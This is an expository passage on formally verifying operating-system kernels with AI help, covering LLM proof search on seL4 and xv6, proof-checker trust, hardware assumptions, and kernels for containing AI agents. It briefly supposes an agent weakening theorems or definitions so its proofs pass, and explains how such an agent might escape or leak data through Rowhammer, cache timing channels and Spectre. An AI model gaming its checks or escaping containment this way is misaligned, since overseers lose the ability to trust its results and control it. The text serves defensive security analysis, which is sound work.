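Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025), in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, introduce Rocq with a textbook theorem: n + 0 = n for every natural number n. Rocq defines addition by recursion on the first number, so 0 + m = m and (k + 1) + m = (k + m) + 1. A model's attempt might go like this:

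1. The model proposes that both sides are equal by computation. Rocq rejects this, because it can't compute n + 0 without knowing whether n is zero.
2. The model proposes induction on n. Rocq returns two goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and (k + 1) + 0 = k + 1 under the assumption that k + 0 = k.
3. The model proves 0 + 0 = 0 by computation, which Rocq accepts.
4. The model unfolds the definition of addition in the other goal, which becomes (k + 0) + 1 = k + 1. It then uses the assumption to replace k + 0 with k, and no goals remain.

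For harder theorems, the loop becomes a search. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built such a system for seL4's proofs. At each point in a proof, a model proposes 128 possible next steps and Isabelle tries them. If a step fails because it cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names. Other tools discard goals that have a counterexample or duplicate earlier ones. The system then continues from the partial proofs with the highest score, which is essentially:

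**score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k**

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th step. Dividing by the number of steps k stops the search from favouring short proofs just because they are short. If the search runs out of attempts, an older tool called Sledgehammer passes the remaining goals to automatic solvers.

Most of the steps the model proposes do not advance the proof. For one theorem about adding machine integers, it proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicate states, and 52% of the remaining states had counterexamples, so they could not be proved.

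### Why a proof's author doesn't matter

A proof assistant has a small core that checks every step of a proof. (Proof engineers also call this core a kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system kernel.) As *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) explains, the core accepts a proof only if each step follows from the stated assumptions and the rules of logic. The check is the same whether an expert or an AI model wrote the proof, so an unreliable author can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted, as long as the core itself is correct.

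The check doesn't cover whether the theorem is worth proving. An agent that can edit the project could weaken the theorem, or change a definition it depends on, until the proof becomes easy. In the sorting example, it could delete the condition that every integer occurs equally often in the input and output. People therefore have to settle the theorem and its definitions before the agent starts, and make sure the final proof still refers to them.

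A proof can also rest on something that nobody has proved. Proof assistants let users add axioms, which the core accepts without proof. A user who adds the axiom 0 = 1 can prove any statement. Proof assistants also have placeholders, such as "sorry" in Isabelle and Lean, that let a user skip a proof and return to it later. *LARK* (2026), a system that proves properties of AI-written programs for graphics processors, accepts only Lean proofs that contain no "sorry" and use only standard axioms. Any project with AI-written proofs needs a rule like this, and a program can enforce it.

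The proof assistant's core could itself have a bug that lets a false proof through. This may matter more for AI than for human authors, because an automatic search tries far more steps. He and colleagues recorded 7.8 million attempted steps on just 241 theorems that their system failed to prove. A search that large could hit a flaw that people would never encounter by accident. Checking the same theorem in another proof assistant would make such a bug less likely to go unnoticed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean, although the results in their paper come from the Rocq version.

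### Re-proving existing theorems

Most experiments use software that people have already verified. The researchers remove the human proofs, give a model the theorems, and count how many of its proofs the checker accepts.

*Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2025) used FSCQ, a verified file system. Bayazıt and colleagues used Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems, and a collection of theorems about Haskell's standard library. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its system on seL4, as did He and colleagues. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) presents Aria, which gives an entire lemma to a general coding agent such as Claude Code and lets it choose its approach.

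| Study | Theorems | Model and method | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | FSCQ | General models, including GPT-4o | 38% |
| Bayazıt and colleagues | 187 about Haskell's library | Five models, one attempt each | Up to 51.9% |
| Bayazıt and colleagues | 579 from Verdi | The same five models | Up to 30.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 660 from seL4 | Small specialised model, up to 256 attempts | 51.7% |
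| He and colleagues | About 2,800 from seL4 | Small specialised model with search and solvers | 77.6% |
| *Harnessing Code Agents* | 318 from reglang, a Rocq library | Coding agent with a checking harness | 100% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the theorems differ in difficulty and the models received different help. In the Haskell project, OpenAI's o4-mini proved 51.9% of the theorems when the prompt included the preceding part of the file and the definitions and lemmas used in the original proof. With neither, it proved 27.8%. In Verdi, removing both reduced its success rate from 29.7% to 7.8%.

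Zhang and colleagues likewise supplied the definitions and lemmas used in the human proofs. In a test on 105 of the theorems, their specialised model proved 57 with this material and 24 without it. Choosing the right lemmas is a large part of the work in a project with tens of thousands of them, so the overall rate of 51.7% probably overstates what the model could do for an engineer who didn't already have a proof. The 341 successful proofs had 670 steps in total, or about two each.

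He and colleagues did not give their system the lemmas from the original proof, but they trained its model on about 26,000 other seL4 theorems. The system proved 89.0% of the theorems in a randomly selected test set and 69.8% of those in a harder set, which came from parts of the project excluded from the training data.

The system proved 77.6% of the theorems overall, but those theorems account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. These figures imply that the human proofs averaged about 3 lines for the theorems it proved and about 18 for those it didn't. Among theorems with human proofs longer than ten lines, it proved about 20%. If effort grows in proportion to proof length and the system saves 36.2% of it, the same effort would produce about 1.57 times as much proof. By the quadratic law, that would cover a specification only about 25% larger, since 1.25² is roughly 1.57.

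The researchers also estimate that their system could save experts 71% of their effort. They measured how much of each human proof the system had to be given before it could finish the rest. The estimate seems too optimistic, because someone who can write the first half of a correct proof has usually already found the approach. It also gives a two-line proof the same weight as a fifty-line one.

A model may also have seen the original proofs during training, since all these projects are public. Bayazıt and colleagues found that some of the longer proofs their models produced for Verdi were identical to the human-written ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 94% of the successful proofs differed from the originals, so copying probably explains little of that result.

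Coding agents seem to have made AI much better at writing proofs during 2026. Aria's agent proved every lemma its developers gave it in several projects, with no help from a Rocq expert. Earlier language-model provers had proved about one in eight lemmas on reglang. A better model may explain part of this improvement, but the freedom to explore a project and run the checker repeatedly probably matters too. In tests by He et al. on 200 seL4 theorems, DeepSeek's general model proved 5.5% alone and 52% with search, retrieval of similar proofs and solvers. He et al. also gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a theorem stating that swapping two capabilities leaves all kernel objects valid. Both models failed, even after several rounds of error messages, although the human proof has three steps.

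### Finding the invariants

In all these experiments, the models receive theorems that people have already found to be true, useful and provable from earlier lemmas. Someone verifying a new kernel has to discover such theorems first, which takes up much of the effort.

Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and repeatedly adds 2, and we want to prove that x is never 7. Induction on this statement fails, because x = 5 satisfies it and the next step gives 7. We have to find a stronger statement, that x is always even. Every step preserves this invariant, and it implies that x is never 7. The rest of the proof is trivial once the invariant is known, but a model that can complete the proof from there may still be unable to find the invariant.

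seL4 needed more than 150 invariants, many of which depended on each other. A benchmark that supplies them measures how well a model can carry out a plan that people spent years developing. It can still be a good guide to maintenance, where a small change to the code breaks many proofs but leaves most of the statements intact.

### A kernel verified in 102 days

xv6 is a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and includes a file system and device drivers. It runs on several cores, uses many separate locks, and accepts interrupts while kernel code is running. seL4's designers avoided most of these features because they make proofs harder, whereas xv6's developers didn't design it for verification.

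Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to write the proof in Rocq. The proof applies directly to the compiled kernel, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. The hardware model covers eight cores, a disk controller that accesses memory on its own, and power failures at any moment. Another core's hardware can read a page table between two writes, which made one version of the KVM code insecure.

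To keep this manageable, the researchers used a concurrent form of separation logic, the method behind the Nitro Isolation Engine's contracts. Each function's proof covers only what the function owns, such as its core's registers. For shared data, such as a table protected by a lock, the proof relies on an invariant that all cores must maintain. The agents could therefore work on one function at a time without listing every order in which the cores might act.

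The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This requires the kernel to load the right program, set up its memory correctly, and handle every interrupt that arrives in the meantime. The theorem also covers unverified programs in a sandbox. Such a program can print anything, but it can't corrupt the kernel, and it can change only files that were already open when it started.

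The theorem restricts what xv6 may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a system that froze at start-up would also satisfy it. The researchers point out that xv6 does respond when run in an emulator. They have not proved noninterference, so one process might still learn another's secrets through the kernel. seL4's theorems still establish more for someone who wants to keep an AI agent away from confidential data.

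The proof has about 1.6 million lines, including those about user programs. That is about 240 lines per line of kernel code, compared with about 24 in seL4's first proof. Rocq checks the whole proof, so nobody has to read it to trust the result. Its length may make it hard for people to repair, but agents could do the repairs. The move to Lean suggests that redoing even a very large proof has become practical.

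If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked full-time on xv6, they spent less than one person-year on it, including developing their framework. seL4 took 20 person-years, and repeating it might have taken 10, so AI seems to have reduced the human labour by a factor of roughly ten to twenty, though it also required computing power. This estimate is very rough because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on a mature logic and an existing processor model, and they proved different properties from those proved for seL4.

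Under the quadratic law, a saving of this size would let the same amount of labour cover a specification about three to four and a half times as large. But the law is based on proofs that people wrote, and it may not describe human effort in projects like this one. If agents do the mostly routine work of checking every operation against every invariant, the amount of computation might still grow quadratically while the human work of designing invariants grows more slowly. Nobody has tested this on a much larger kernel.

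### When the model's own reasoning replaces the checker

*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) applies AI to much larger programs, but its system produces no machine-checked proofs. FM-Agent writes a specification for each function in ordinary English, and a language model then reasons about whether the code meets it.

The system infers what a function should do mainly from the code that calls it. For example, a C compiler written by Claude has a function that checks whether a word is a C keyword. The function rejects any word whose first character isn't on a list of 16, so it wrongly rejects the keyword "nullptr". A specification based on the function's own code would repeat this mistake, but one based on its callers requires the function to recognise all C keywords, which exposes the bug.

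The model then works through the function, describing what must be true after each block of code. If its description of the final state doesn't imply the specification, FM-Agent reports a potential bug and tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers it. It discards suspected bugs that it can't confirm this way.

FM-Agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyse four AI-written systems with 277,000 lines of code in about two days. It found 522 new bugs, including 23 in the 15,000-line kernel of the VibeOS operating system. In the C compiler, it found 339 bugs, while a simpler version that used neither the callers nor step-by-step reasoning found 57.

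FM-Agent uses a test to confirm each bug it reports. The evidence is strongest when the researchers can compare the test's output with that of an established program, such as the GCC compiler. Where no such program exists, FM-Agent compares the output with its own specification, which could be wrong. When it finds no bug in a function, only the model's reasoning supports the conclusion that the function is correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot ensure soundness", which means it can miss bugs. It also doesn't handle concurrent code.

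*OSFoundry* (2026) describes agents that wrote a complete operating system from structured specifications. The system boots and passes its functional tests, but the developers likewise don't claim formal correctness. Methods like these could make ordinary software much better, and they already work on systems larger than any that have been proved correct. But they don't provide the assurance that a verified kernel offers for containing an agent, because an agent could escape through a single remaining bug.

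### Specifications after cheap proofs

In the programme for the 2026 seL4 Summit, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the company Kry10 argues that formal methods are finally ready for wide use and that AI "is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry". Ding and colleagues think proof generation has advanced so much that writing specifications has become one of the main obstacles for large systems. Both could be right, and how much the obstacle matters depends on the kind of specification.

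A large proof contains thousands of intermediate specifications, such as invariants and descriptions of individual functions. An AI system can safely write these because mistakes in them can only waste time. If an invariant is false, or too weak to support the final theorem, the proof fails and the agent has to try another. In the xv6 project, agents helped write the intermediate specifications, but expert judgement was still necessary. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

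No proof shows that the final theorem, its definitions and the hardware model describe what people want. An AI system could write a theorem that appears to guarantee confidentiality but leaves out error codes, and then prove it correctly. People have to find such gaps, although an AI system can help by looking for insecure programs that satisfy the theorem.

Evidence about AI-written specifications is scarcer and less encouraging than evidence about AI-written proofs. In *OSVBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues asked 12 models to write complete specifications for parts of Hyperkernel, the research kernel verified with an SMT solver. The models received a description of how the kernel should work and code that might contain bugs. Their performance on the 245 tasks was limited and varied greatly between models. None was a late-2026 agent that could test and revise its specifications, so newer systems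 may well do better.

In INSPECTA, the project led by Collins Aerospace, AI agents can develop system models, component code, contracts and proofs for software that runs on seL4, according to John Hatcliff of Kansas State University. At fixed points in the workflow, people help with the design, specify and validate the required properties, and audit the results. Hatcliff promises experimental results in his abstract but gives no figures, so it isn't yet clear how much labour the agents save.

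The xv6 result makes it considerably more plausible that verifying a kernel of about seL4's size is affordable, at least when experts design the proof. It doesn't show that the method works for a kernel ten times as large or for a confidentiality theorem, or that engineers without that expertise could direct the agents. A noninterference proof for xv6 would be a good next test, because the researchers would have to decide exactly what each process may learn about the others before any agent could start on the proof.

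## What the proofs assume about hardware, tools and start-up

The third premise is that the proofs' assumptions about the machine and the tools hold in practice. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists that kernel's assumptions, and other verified kernels need similar ones. Some of these assumptions, if false, would let a program take over the whole machine, while others would only let it obtain information it shouldn't have.

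### Assembly and start-up code

seL4 contains about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, with a similar amount for other architectures, and the proof takes this code to be correct. Most of it runs when the processor enters or leaves the kernel. It saves one program's registers, loads those of the next, and switches the processor back to user mode. If it failed to load one register, the next program might find another program's data there. If it left the processor in kernel mode, the next program would control the machine.

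The proof also begins only once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent initial state, which about 1,200 lines of boot code have to produce. The proofs about invariants show that every operation preserves them if they held beforehand. If the boot code gave the first user program a capability for free memory that overlapped the kernel's own data, the invariants would be false from the start, and the proofs would not guarantee that they held after any later operation.

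The boot code has to find out what memory the machine has, which varies between machines. Schwyn's abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit notes that the memory layout of embedded Arm boards is known at build time, while Arm servers report theirs only when they start. The separate start-up program he proposes for multikernels would also make it easier to specify the state the kernel requires. The seL4 team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct, but only down to an executable specification.

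The start-up software also has to load the right kernel. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes servers that check their start-up software for changes and go out of service if they find any. AWS points out that unmodified code can still be wrong, which matters most for code that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip. AWS has therefore applied formal methods to its boot code.

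### Address translation and devices

Looking up an address in a page table is slow, so processors keep recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When the kernel changes a page table, it must make the processor discard the old translation. Suppose program A gives up a page of memory and the kernel retypes it as a page table. seL4's invariants guarantee that no reference to the old page remains in the kernel's data, but if the kernel did not clear the TLB, A could still write to the page and so take over the machine.

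seL4's proof assumes that the kernel manages the TLB and other caches correctly. Trustworthy Systems calls the extension of the proofs to the TLB a "hitherto-unsolved problem" and lists it as current research. Other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, but fitting such results into one framework with seL4's proofs remains difficult.

The kernel's own code uses translated addresses too. The formal model of C treats memory as a plain function from addresses to bytes, which is accurate only if the kernel's addresses always translate to the correct physical locations. The team worked out which conditions guarantee this and proved that the kernel maintains them. However, Isabelle doesn't check that the conditions are complete, and the seL4 developers acknowledge that readers have to trust them on this.

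Devices cause a bigger practical problem because network cards, disk controllers and graphics processors can read and write memory directly, bypassing the processor's page tables. seL4's proofs assume that the machine has no such devices or that none of them misbehaves. A network driver on seL4 is an ordinary user program, but it tells the card which addresses to use, so an attacker who took over the driver could have the card write an incoming packet over the kernel. Even with a device that has no direct access to memory, writing to one of its read-only registers may halt the system on some architectures.

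One remedy is to verify the driver. This requires an accurate model of the device, but Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney writes in his summit abstract that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group derives verified device specifications from the hardware source code of an open-source chip, which isn't possible for most commercial devices. The other remedy is an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts a device's access to memory much as page tables restrict a program's. Heiser describes how seL4 can run unmodified Linux drivers in virtual machines behind an IOMMU so that they can't compromise the rest of the system. According to the summit abstracts, his group is working on a clean model for IOMMU support.

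### Faulty processors and Rowhammer

Formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets now exist, and seL4's check of the binary uses them. But a particular chip may not follow its description, because it can have design errors, and physical interference can make even a well-designed chip fail. Heiser mentions radiation, overclocking and Rowhammer, and says that nothing is guaranteed in such cases.

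In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. If a flipped bit is in a page table entry, that entry may point to a different page, possibly one that belongs to the kernel. The program flips the bits by accessing only its own memory, which the kernel allows. Cosmic rays can flip bits too, but an attacker can't produce them at will. An AI agent that can run its own code could at least attempt Rowhammer, so anyone relying on a verified kernel needs memory that resists it.

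### Compilers and proof checkers

seL4's translation validation removes the need to trust the compiler on 32-bit Arm and, according to Trustworthy Systems, on 64-bit RISC-V. The Nitro Isolation Engine has no comparable check, and Saidi lists the correctness of the Rust compiler among its assumptions.

A compiler bug could, hypothetically, expose one customer's data to the next even though the proof about the Rust code is still valid. Compilers often remove writes to memory if nothing seems to read the result. The engine erases a guest's memory before reusing it, and a faulty compiler might wrongly remove that erasure. A check like seL4's should detect this, because the binary would leave memory in a different state from the source code. AWS also tests the engine, and the tests would probably catch an error this crude but might miss a subtler one.

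Such errors are plausible. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. Of these bugs, 202 were in LLVM, a compiler framework that the standard Rust compiler also uses to generate machine code. Developers have fixed most of the bugs, and code as small as the isolation engine may never trigger the ones that remain. But Yang and colleagues warn that compiler bugs are more common in unusual code, such as kernels.

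The proof checker could also be wrong, but the seL4 developers consider this very unlikely because Isabelle's core is small and a separate program can recheck its proofs. They have somewhat less confidence in two of the solvers that compare the binary with the C code. They advise anyone who worries about the proof to worry about the hardware and low-level code first.

### How a shared cache reveals another program's activity

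A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the processor has used recently. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, considers a Trojan program T that wants to send a secret to a spy program S. They share no memory and have no permitted way to communicate, but they take turns on the same processor core. One known attack, Prime+Probe, works like this:

1. S fills the cache by reading its own memory.
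2. T runs. The cache has many sections, called sets. To send a 1, T reads memory that displaces S's data from one of the sets. To send a 0, it leaves that set alone.
3. S reads its own memory again and times each read. A slow read means that the data had to come from main memory, so T sent a 1. A fast read means a 0.

With 64 sets, T could send up to 64 bits per turn, so a 256-bit encryption key would take at least four turns. Noise makes real attacks slower. T doesn't have to be designed to leak data, because an ordinary encryption program can reveal its key if the key affects which addresses the program reads.

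seL4's confidentiality theorem can't rule this out, because its model of the processor doesn't include time. An instruction set defines what each instruction does to registers and memory but deliberately not how long it takes. In the model, a read returns the same value and leads to the same state whether or not the data was in the cache. Two runs with different secrets can therefore look identical to S in the model, although S could tell them apart with a clock on a real machine.

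Taking away S's clock wouldn't close the channel, because if S has a fixed amount of processor time, it can count how much work it finishes. The fixed domain schedule doesn't close it either, since it controls when S runs but not what T leaves in the cache.

The confidentiality theorem, unlike the functional correctness and integrity theorems, assumes that the model captures all relevant channels. The seL4 developers write of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." An AI agent that the policy allows only to receive data could therefore still send some back through the cache if a program on the other side measured the cache's timing.

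### Spectre and Meltdown

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in January 2018, made timing channels much more dangerous. Modern processors predict which way a program will branch and start executing that path before the branch is resolved. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but the data they loaded along that path stays in the cache.

Spectre exploits such wrong guesses. Suppose a program gives the kernel the number of a table entry, and the kernel checks that the number is within the table's limits before reading the entry. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies a number that is too large. The processor briefly reads a secret beyond the end of the table and uses it to choose another address to load. It soon discards both results, but the attacker can learn from the cache which address it loaded.

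A functional correctness proof can show that the check always comes before the read in the execution order the instruction set defines. That order doesn't include the processor's wrong guess, so code can be proved correct and still leak data this way.

Meltdown let a user program read kernel memory on the affected processors, mostly Intel's, without needing suitable code in the kernel. The memory was present in the program's page table but marked as forbidden, and the processor enforced the restriction too late. A kernel could have set up every page table correctly and still be vulnerable. Cheang (2023), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Secure Information Flow for Hardware Platforms*, concludes from attacks of this general kind that processors haven't provided the strong memory isolation they are meant to provide.

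These attacks showed that attackers can exploit behaviour of real processors that the model leaves out, but they did not refute any theorem about seL4. The attacks only read memory, so the integrity theorem still applies. Reading a capability doesn't give an attacker its rights, because seL4 keeps capabilities in kernel memory and programs refer to them only by position. Attackers can still use any passwords or encryption keys they read.

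### Time protection

Time protection is an operating system's attempt to prevent these leaks. The system can either partition each piece of hardware state that can affect timing, so that T and S have separate parts, or reset it whenever the processor switches between them.

A kernel can partition larger caches through a method called cache colouring. In many of these caches, the physical address of some data determines which set holds it. Suppose a cache has 1,024 sets that hold 64 bytes each, and memory comes in pages of 4,096 bytes. Each page then covers 64 sets, which divides the cache into 16 groups, or colours. If the kernel gives T only pages of the first eight colours and S only pages of the other eight, neither can displace the other's data. However, the hardware fixes the number and size of the colours, so programs may get more or less cache than they need. The kernel also has some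 data that all programs depend on, which it has to flush from the cache at every switch.

The smallest caches are inside each core and can't be divided this way. If one of them has 64 sets of 64-byte lines, a single page covers every set, so there is only one colour. The kernel has to flush these caches, along with the TLB and the tables the processor uses to predict branches. Flushing can take longer if T has changed a lot of data, which would give S another signal. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time to start S, which is called padding.

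Padding requires an upper limit on how long a switch can take. Heiser reports that an earlier timing analysis of seL4 became outdated after Arm stopped publishing how long instructions take. His group has since redone the analysis for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

The hardware has to support flushing. Sison cites experiments by his colleague Ge, who found in 2019 that x86 and the two Arm platforms tested had no way to flush much of the state inside a core. Some of the features that hold this state couldn't be switched off either, so software couldn't close every channel. On x86, flushing the smallest cache also meant flushing all the larger ones, which was very slow. A kernel can sometimes overwrite a cache with harmless data instead, but verifying that this works requires knowing exactly how the cache chooses what to replace. Manufacturers would probably find it easier to add a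 flush instruction than to disclose that.

Sison's group worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, a RISC-V platform that has the missing features. A single instruction, fence.t, flushes all the state inside a core and then waits until a set time. The platform's large cache can have partitions of different sizes, and the kernel can flush each one separately. Cheshire shows that such hardware can be built, but most servers don't have it.

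A proof of time protection doesn't depend on how many cycles each instruction takes. If timing depends only on hardware state, and the state that can affect S is the same whatever T did, then S's timing is the same too. The proof still assumes that the hardware satisfies the contract, for example by flushing everything it is specified to flush.

As of 2026, this proof is unfinished. Sison and his colleagues have formalised the requirements and are integrating them into seL4's existing proofs. Sison reports that this integration used to break the correctness proofs in many places, but that a new approach has removed the main cause. The group has also built ways to send data in one direction without a timing channel in the other, but it hasn't yet verified them.

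Time protection also acts mainly when the processor switches between domains, so it wouldn't by itself stop a program from using Spectre against the kernel during its own system call and then examining the cache before its time slice ends.

A simpler measure on existing hardware is to avoid sharing it. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers' virtual machines never share the smaller caches (L1 and L2). This removes the channels through those caches without relying on the kernel. A larger cache that serves several cores would still need partitioning, and giving every small AI agent its own core would be expensive.

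### How verified software has failed

Two studies looked for bugs in verified software other than kernels. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other services;
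- 3 in the verification tools;
- 2 in the specifications.

The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching, even though they looked specifically for them. Mature unverified systems had many known protocol bugs.

Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment. Verdi's server was written to receive a whole request in one read from the network and crashed when only part arrived. Chapar's servers were designed for a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. In another case, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory, which the proof hadn't covered. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

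The other bugs could have undermined the proofs themselves. Two of the bugs in the tools could make them accept incorrect programs. In IronFleet, the researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that stops the server from executing a request twice, and the changed code still passed verification. Users might well have expected protection against this, but the developers replied that they had known about the gap in the specification and that their definition of correctness didn't include that property.

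Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, the verified C compiler. One test program compared −1 with an expression that can only be 0 or 1, and the compiled program wrongly found that −1 was the larger. This bug and five others like it were in a part of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, and CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof. Two further bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced instructions with numbers that were too large, and the next tool in the chain rejected them.

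The researchers found bugs in the optimising stage of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could no longer find any wrong code produced by its development version. Regehr, who co-wrote the study, later described two ways to gain confidence in CompCert: checking details such as its formal descriptions of C and x86 processors, and comparing its output with that of other compilers, as the study had done.

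Neither study proves that verified code is free of bugs. Fonseca and colleagues examined only three research prototypes and did not look for bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware. Both studies still found that proofs worked well where they applied and that errors clustered at the boundaries of what the proofs covered. The known defects in seL4's verified versions were likewise in unverified parts, such as the start-up code.

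### Comparing the assumptions with the code they replace

Verification clearly reduces the amount of code that must be trusted. The seL4 proof covers 8,500 lines of C and leaves roughly 1,500 lines of assembly and boot code for people to review. Most of the other assumptions apply to unverified kernels too, since they also depend on the processor, the compiler and well-behaved devices. The proof also requires trust in the proof checker and the formal models, which seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of removing most of the kernel's potential bugs.

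Some of the remaining assumptions are also easy to check. Reviewers can read 1,500 lines, and developers can test the places where verified and unverified code meet. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that focused on these places and detected 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

The assumption about hardware is easy to state but hard to check, because a modern processor is far more complex than seL4 and its design is usually secret. Buyers can test a chip or choose an open design, but they can't inspect most commercial processors the way they can read boot code.

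The third premise therefore seems reasonable for integrity on simple, well-understood hardware whose devices are under control. It fails for confidentiality when untrusted programs share an ordinary processor, which has known timing channels. Until processors with full support for time protection are widely available, an operator with valuable secrets should keep them off any core that an untrusted agent uses, and preferably off the same machine.

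## Building a larger system on a verified kernel

seL4 has no file system, no network stack and almost no device drivers, so a useful system built on it contains far more unproved code than proved code. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes" (operating systems). The fourth premise is that developers can either prove this other code as well or put it where its failure does no harm. In practice they do some of each. They divide the system into components, let the kernel isolate them, and prove only the few components on which the security property depends.

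### Dividing the system

Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, list what someone has to prove about such a system. (They worked for General Dynamics, which sold a related kernel, and for NICTA, so they had an interest in the method.)

1. The system starts up as designed, with the intended components and capabilities.
2. The kernel and the trusted components don't violate the property, even if attackers control other parts of the system.
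3. The untrusted components can't violate the property whatever they do, because their capabilities don't allow it.

Designers usually need several attempts to divide a system well. Andronick and Klein, in *Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems*, describe a cycle in which designers propose a set of components, give each one the fewest capabilities it can work with, and look for components that could still violate the security policy. Those components belong to the trusted base. If one is too large to verify, the designers divide it again.

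Software written for another operating system can run in a virtual machine, which the other components can treat like any native component. An ordinary user program, the virtual machine monitor, handles most of the simulation of a computer. Each virtual machine has its own monitor, so an attacker who takes over a monitor can't reach the other components. Operating systems other than Linux can also run this way. In an abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit, Bill Nguyen of UNSW Sydney describes a monitor that boots Windows on x86 processors, although seL4 has no security proofs for x86.

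### A firewall between two untrusted components

Suppose component A is a Linux virtual machine connected to the internet, and component B controls a machine in a factory. Every message that B receives from A should satisfy some rule R, for example that it is a correctly formatted request for a temperature reading. The designer puts a firewall F between them. A can write to buffer 1, which F can read, and F can write to buffer 2, which B can read. The argument needs facts from three places:

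- **The kernel:** a program can change only what its capabilities allow, and it can't gain authority that the policy denies it.
- **The configuration:** only F can write to buffer 2. A and B have no other channel between them, and A controls no device that could write to buffer 2 or to B's memory.
- **The firewall:** F puts a message in buffer 2 only if the message satisfies R.

Buffer 2 starts empty. The facts about the kernel and the configuration imply that A cannot change it. B can only read it. If we treat writing a message as one step, F adds only messages that satisfy R. So buffer 2 never contains a message that violates R, and we can show this without analysing the code of A or B.

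The argument fails if any of these facts is false. If the configuration also gave A and B a shared page of memory, A could bypass the firewall even if the firewall and kernel were both correct. The firewall could also contain a subtle mistake. Suppose F checks a message in buffer 1 and then copies it to buffer 2. A might run between these steps and replace the message. The kernel won't prevent this, because A has permission to write to buffer 1. F therefore has to copy the message into its own memory first, then check and forward that copy.

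The conclusion also covers only messages. A and B could still communicate through a timing channel if both cooperated, and a request that satisfies R might still harm B if R is too permissive.

### Proving the design of a complete device

The firewall's configuration never changes, but the device described earlier, which connects a terminal to either of two networks, is harder to verify because its trusted manager repeatedly deletes the Linux router and creates a new one with different capabilities. Andronick and Klein report a proof in Isabelle/HOL that no data from network A can reach network B through a model of this device.

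In the model, every component, memory area and network card has a flag that records whether it might contain data from network A. When x writes to y, or y reads from x, the flag of y changes as follows:

**new flag(y) = (flag(x) or flag(y)) and not wiped**

Here "wiped" is true only if the operation erases y. At the start, only network A's card has its flag set. The manager's program is a list of instructions: wait for a command, delete the router, wipe the terminal's network card, create a new router, and grant it access to the chosen network. Each untrusted component repeats a single instruction, "do anything your capabilities allow", forever. At each step, any component may run next. The theorem is that the flag of network B's card is not set in any state the device can reach.

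The proof relies on an invariant with several parts. For example, the router never holds capabilities for both networks, and it never holds a capability for network B while anything it can access has its flag set. The most intricate part describes the router's state at each point in the manager's list. Just before the manager grants access to network B, the router must be free of data from network A. This is true because the manager has deleted the old router and hasn't given the new one access to A.

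This proof took someone with little experience of Isabelle about six weeks. Modelling the device in SPIN, which automatically explores all the states of a model, took less than a day, but SPIN could handle the final design only with further simplifications.

The theorem is about the design, so the researchers still had to show that the manager's 1,500 lines of code follow the list of instructions, that the model describes seL4's operations correctly, and that the real device starts with the right capabilities. In a later report with the same title, Andronick, Klein and Murray (2012) present a framework that takes the code of all the components, states which theorems must still be proved about each part, and combines them into one theorem about the whole system.

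### HACMS: attacks on real vehicles

The best-known practical test of this approach is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its work on a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. A "Red Team" of professional attackers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious flaws in every vehicle. The attackers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

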